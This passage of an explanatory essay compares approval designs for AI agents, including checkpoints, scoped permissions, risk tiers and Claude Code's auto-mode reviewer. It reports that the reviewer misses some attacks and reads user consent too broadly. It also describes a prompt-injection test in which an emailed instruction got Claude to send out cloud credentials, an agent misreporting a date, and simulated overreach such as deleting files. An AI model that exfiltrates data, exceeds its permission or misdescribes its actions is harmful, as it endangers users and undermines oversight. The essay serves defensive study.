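A person can also approve a whole plan at once. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so they seem to give this decision some thought. But according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, their answer also sets the permissions for the work that follows. The user can approve the plan and start in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or send it back. The session stays in the chosen mode after the planned work is done, unless the user changes it. A user can also approve a plan by accident, because the key combination that normally switches modes approves the plan when pressed at this prompt.

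Plan approval therefore keeps one decision valid for a long time, and the agent may not do what the plan describes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The most common error was that the agent described a step differently from how it carried it out. In one case, the agent wrote July 4 in its description but had selected July 9. Approving the plan in advance would not have caught this error, because the plan would have shown the right date.

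Zhou and colleagues propose checkpoints inside the task. At each one, the user confirms the result so far. If something is wrong, the user looks back for the first bad step and corrects it, and the agent redoes the work from there. With an accuracy of *p* per step, the chance that a stretch of *k* steps contains an error is

1 − *p*^*k*

For the shopping task in their study, *p* was 87.5%, which gives a 23% chance of at least one error in two steps, 41% in four and 66% in eight. Longer stretches between checks mean fewer checks, but it takes longer to find an error and redo the work. The method works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. In one five-step example, the first two steps are the least reliable. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the method places the remaining checks after steps 2 and 3 and at the end.

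In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks with checkpoints took 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Most of the gain came from tasks with early errors, where checkpoints cut the time by about 29%. When the error came late, checkpoints increased the time by 4.5%. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the checkpoints.

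Each participant tried both versions and had more questions to answer with checkpoints, so the result is stronger evidence for asking at better moments than for asking less often. The study also measured time, not harm. The model assumes that users recognize an error whenever they look, but the eight people in the earlier sessions missed an existing error in five of 40 runs. It also assumes that the agent can redo any step, which isn't true of a deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

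A checkpoint approval ends after a number of steps, not minutes, so a stretch that includes a long wait still leaves time for drift.

Batching is simpler: the system collects several requests and shows them together. This reduces interruptions but delays review. If requests arrive evenly and the person answers once an hour, the average request is half an hour old before anyone reads it. A long batch may also be harder to review. In the checkpoint experiment, people spent 38% less time on each confirmation when they had only the most recent steps to check than when they had the whole task, and some participants said that a single review at the end left them unsure where to look. They were checking finished work, so this is only indirect evidence about permission requests. With an "approve all" button, one careless click could approve 20 actions.

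### Reusing an approval within stated limits

"Always allow" usually covers a whole tool. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe a user who lets an agent search for prices in a sales folder and thereby also lets it search the entire home directory. Their program, ConLeash, sits between the agent and its tools and describes each call by four properties:

- where the data comes from
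- where it goes
- how sensitive it is
- what the call does, such as read or delete

An earlier approval covers a new call only if the call stays within the approved limits on all four. Otherwise, ConLeash asks again and offers several scopes, such as this file only or the whole parent folder. The user can also set rules that no later approval overrides, such as "never send files outside the project to external recipients". The program tracks sensitive data as it passes from one tool to the next, so compressing a private file before emailing it doesn't get around the rule.

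On a benchmark of 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond an earlier approval. In 50 real agent sessions, it did slightly worse, catching 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). Those sessions contained 1,435 calls, about 29 each. A user asked to approve only calls that crossed a limit would get about six requests per session, plus any false alarms and the requests that set the first limits.

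In a study of 16 people, participants chose ConLeash's limited form of "always allow" 3.5 times as often as they chose the ordinary form in the comparison system, and 15 preferred ConLeash. These preferences don't show that participants would refuse a harmful request. Choosing "always allow" more often could even be a concern, since it means people granted more lasting permissions, though narrower ones.

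ConLeash limits what an approval covers, not how long it lasts. An approval that covers deleting files in the backup folder would still allow the deletion after the noon backup fails, because the call looks the same as before.

### Predicting the person's answer

A system could also learn what a person usually allows and answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various situations. They built a model that combines a person's earlier answers with those of similar people, and it predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers from the person, and answers from one to four situations raised that by 10.8%. Keeping only the more confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4% but left some decisions to the user.

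Accuracy is a poor measure of safety when people approve nearly everything. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, so a program that always predicted "yes" would be 97% accurate but would never stop anything. The earlier answers may also be careless, as Salerno and colleagues warn, and a model trained on a tired user's clicks would learn to approve the same requests.

The model makes a new prediction each time, so the prediction never expires, but the answers it is based on may be months old. If the owner of the backups had approved the same deletion every day for a year, the model would have good reason to predict another approval, even on the day the noon backup failed.

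### Different periods for different risks

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends matching the approval to the risk. Under this guidance, an agent can read data without asking, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Standing approvals should cover a specific command or resource. High-risk actions should either not qualify for standing approval or require a person to reconfirm it at set intervals.

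AWS sorts actions by risk rather than reversibility, though reversibility is a large part of risk. It doesn't say how long the intervals should be. With the earlier formula and a perfect reviewer, the best renewal period was one hour when an outdated approval did $200 of harm per hour. If the user can easily undo the damage and the harm is only $2 per hour, the best period is ten hours. An irreversible action needs an approval request as close as possible to the moment it runs, because a later renewal can't undo the damage.

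This method depends on sorting the actions correctly. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final classification, because an attacker's text could persuade a language model that a dangerous request is harmless. Models also make mistakes without an attacker. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort 120 tools by their likely consequences, such as deleting or spending, and then simulated blocking each category. This missed 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, its label for what the tool does varied for five of them.

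### An experiment in which fewer requests let more through

Yan's main experiment tested how people use such categories. In August 2026, 113 people who don't work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The overreach included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

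Participants used one of three designs:

- **Approval of each action.** The participant answered all 18 requests.
- **Review by a model.** A language model had judged the actions in advance. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

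| | Approval of each action | Review by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including setting the rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked less than review by a model, but that difference was no longer reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three designs.

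Participants decided very little in advance through their standing rules. Of the 140 rules the 35 participants set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". As a result, participants received requests for 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group, and they approved 133. Those made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

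Participants with standing rules approved overreach far more often than those who approved each action, even though they had about 40% fewer requests and a larger share of their requests deserved a refusal (about 52%, compared with 39%). Having fewer requests might be expected to help people catch more, since it leaves more attention for each one, and research on rare targets suggests that the larger share should have helped too. In the group with the reviewing model, 70% of requests were overreach, and participants still approved nearly half of them.

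The effect of the rules depended on how people answered requests. Participants with standing rules got an average of 5.7 requests about overreach, and another 0.4 overreach actions per person ran without a request. In total, 4.2 overreach actions per person went ahead, compared with 2.8 among participants who decided on each action separately. If both groups had approved overreach requests at the same lower rate, the figure for those with standing rules would have been about 2.7.

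Yan's experiment can't show why these participants approved more. Choosing "ask" may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but nobody tested this. The groups also saw different requests, because "never" rules removed some that participants would probably have refused. The different requests can't account for the whole difference, because the overall share of overreach blocked includes the actions that "never" rules stopped.

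Approval fatigue could still matter despite these results. The session took about 11 minutes, and even 18 requests is far below the 50 or more after which Anthropic's testers did worst. Nothing real was at stake. Some overreach was also harmless or even welcome, and most participants in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But participants also approved actions that weren't harmless. Those with standing rules approved the permanent deletion of the timesheet in 17 of 29 requests, compared with 12 of 34 for those who were asked to approve each action. Some participants had said before the simulated day that the assistant should never take certain actions. When the assistant requested 56 such actions under "ask" rules, participants approved 24.

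Yan had to recruit extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. The difference was 25 percentage points among the people assigned at random, so the extra recruits don't explain it.

Participants reported a high level of control in all three designs, so the weaker protection is hard for users to notice. Yan suggests that, before a user chooses "ask", the system should show examples of the actions that will trigger approval requests. For reversible actions, Yan proposes replacing the question with a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

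### How auto mode decides

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a model reviews Claude Code's actions. Many actions skip this review, including reading and searching files and making edits inside the project folder, which the user can check and undo later. Narrow permissions the user has already granted also still apply.

The reviewer checks most other actions in two stages. The first stage gives only a yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the second stage evaluates the same information with step-by-step reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of actions to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

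The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The reviewer can therefore miss a change in the facts. If the agent read a log at 13:00 reporting that the noon backup had failed, the reviewer at 14:00 would see the deletion command and the owner's message approving it, but not the log. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts for particular risks, such as the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved code changes.

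When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without a screen where it can ask the user, the program stops. The reviewer should never approve some actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

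Auto mode shortens the gap between check and action to about the time the review takes, but the user's permission can still be old. The reviewer has to decide whether something the user wrote earlier covers what the agent wants to do now. According to Anthropic, most of the misses it examined happened at this step. The reviewer correctly identified an action as dangerous but too readily concluded that the user had consented to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In others, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. An approval can therefore last longer than the user intended, even without an "always allow" setting.

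### From an option to the default

Anthropic announced on August 7, 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The change applied to new sessions on individual and team plans from August 14, and Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that day that it had taken effect. Customers on the enterprise plan or using Claude through a cloud provider still had to turn auto mode on. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans the following week.

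According to Anthropic's manual, recent versions of Claude Code use auto mode by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, on every plan and provider. Users who had chosen another default keep it. Organizations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode, as do unattended runs in which nobody has chosen a mode. Those unattended runs refuse actions that need approval unless the developer has provided another way to approve them.

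The manual also describes an option in manual mode that approves a shell command and switches the whole session to auto mode. As with "always allow", a user who is tired of requests can end most of them while answering one. But in auto mode a model reviews the actions, whereas an "always allow" rule lets matching commands run without any review.

### The case against automated reviewers

The reviewer misses some dangerous actions. Its 89% catch rate in Anthropic's August study is far above the testers' 13.6%, but an agent that runs for hours gives it many chances to miss one. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a safety company, to write attacks against auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it caught about half of the attacks it had missed, and its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted,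 so 7% isn't the rate in ordinary use. Yan mentions an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which auto mode missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission.

The agent and the reviewer may also make the same mistakes. The default reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5, which comes from the same company as the agent and may be the same model. If Sonnet 5 isn't available, Claude Code generally uses the session's own model. Two copies of a model could easily misjudge an action in the same way, although this should be less likely because the reviewer sees less of the session. Anthropic doesn't report how often both make the same mistake.

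A person and a model can also miss the same attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with instructions to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the instructions told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that a reviewer that relies on the user's intent finds nothing unusual, because the user supplied the instructions, and the employee had found them plausible too. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment, such as a sandbox that blocks the connection, would reliably have stopped the attack.

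The third objection is that actions go ahead without the person's own judgment. A reviewing model could not take into account the lawyer's phone call about keeping old backups, because no message to the agent mentions it. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the owner has fewer chances to mention the call. When repeated blocks return the session to manual approval, the user has to judge a difficult action after perhaps hours of not following the work.

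People can supervise an agent without approving each step. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users let actions run automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. This works only while someone is watching. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses auto mode for research agents that run overnight, when there may be nobody watching.

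For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. Deleting a company's database backups is such a change, so the owner should still get a request first. Defenders of auto mode can reply that most users weren't exercising much judgment anyway. The August study supports them, but it is about the average user.
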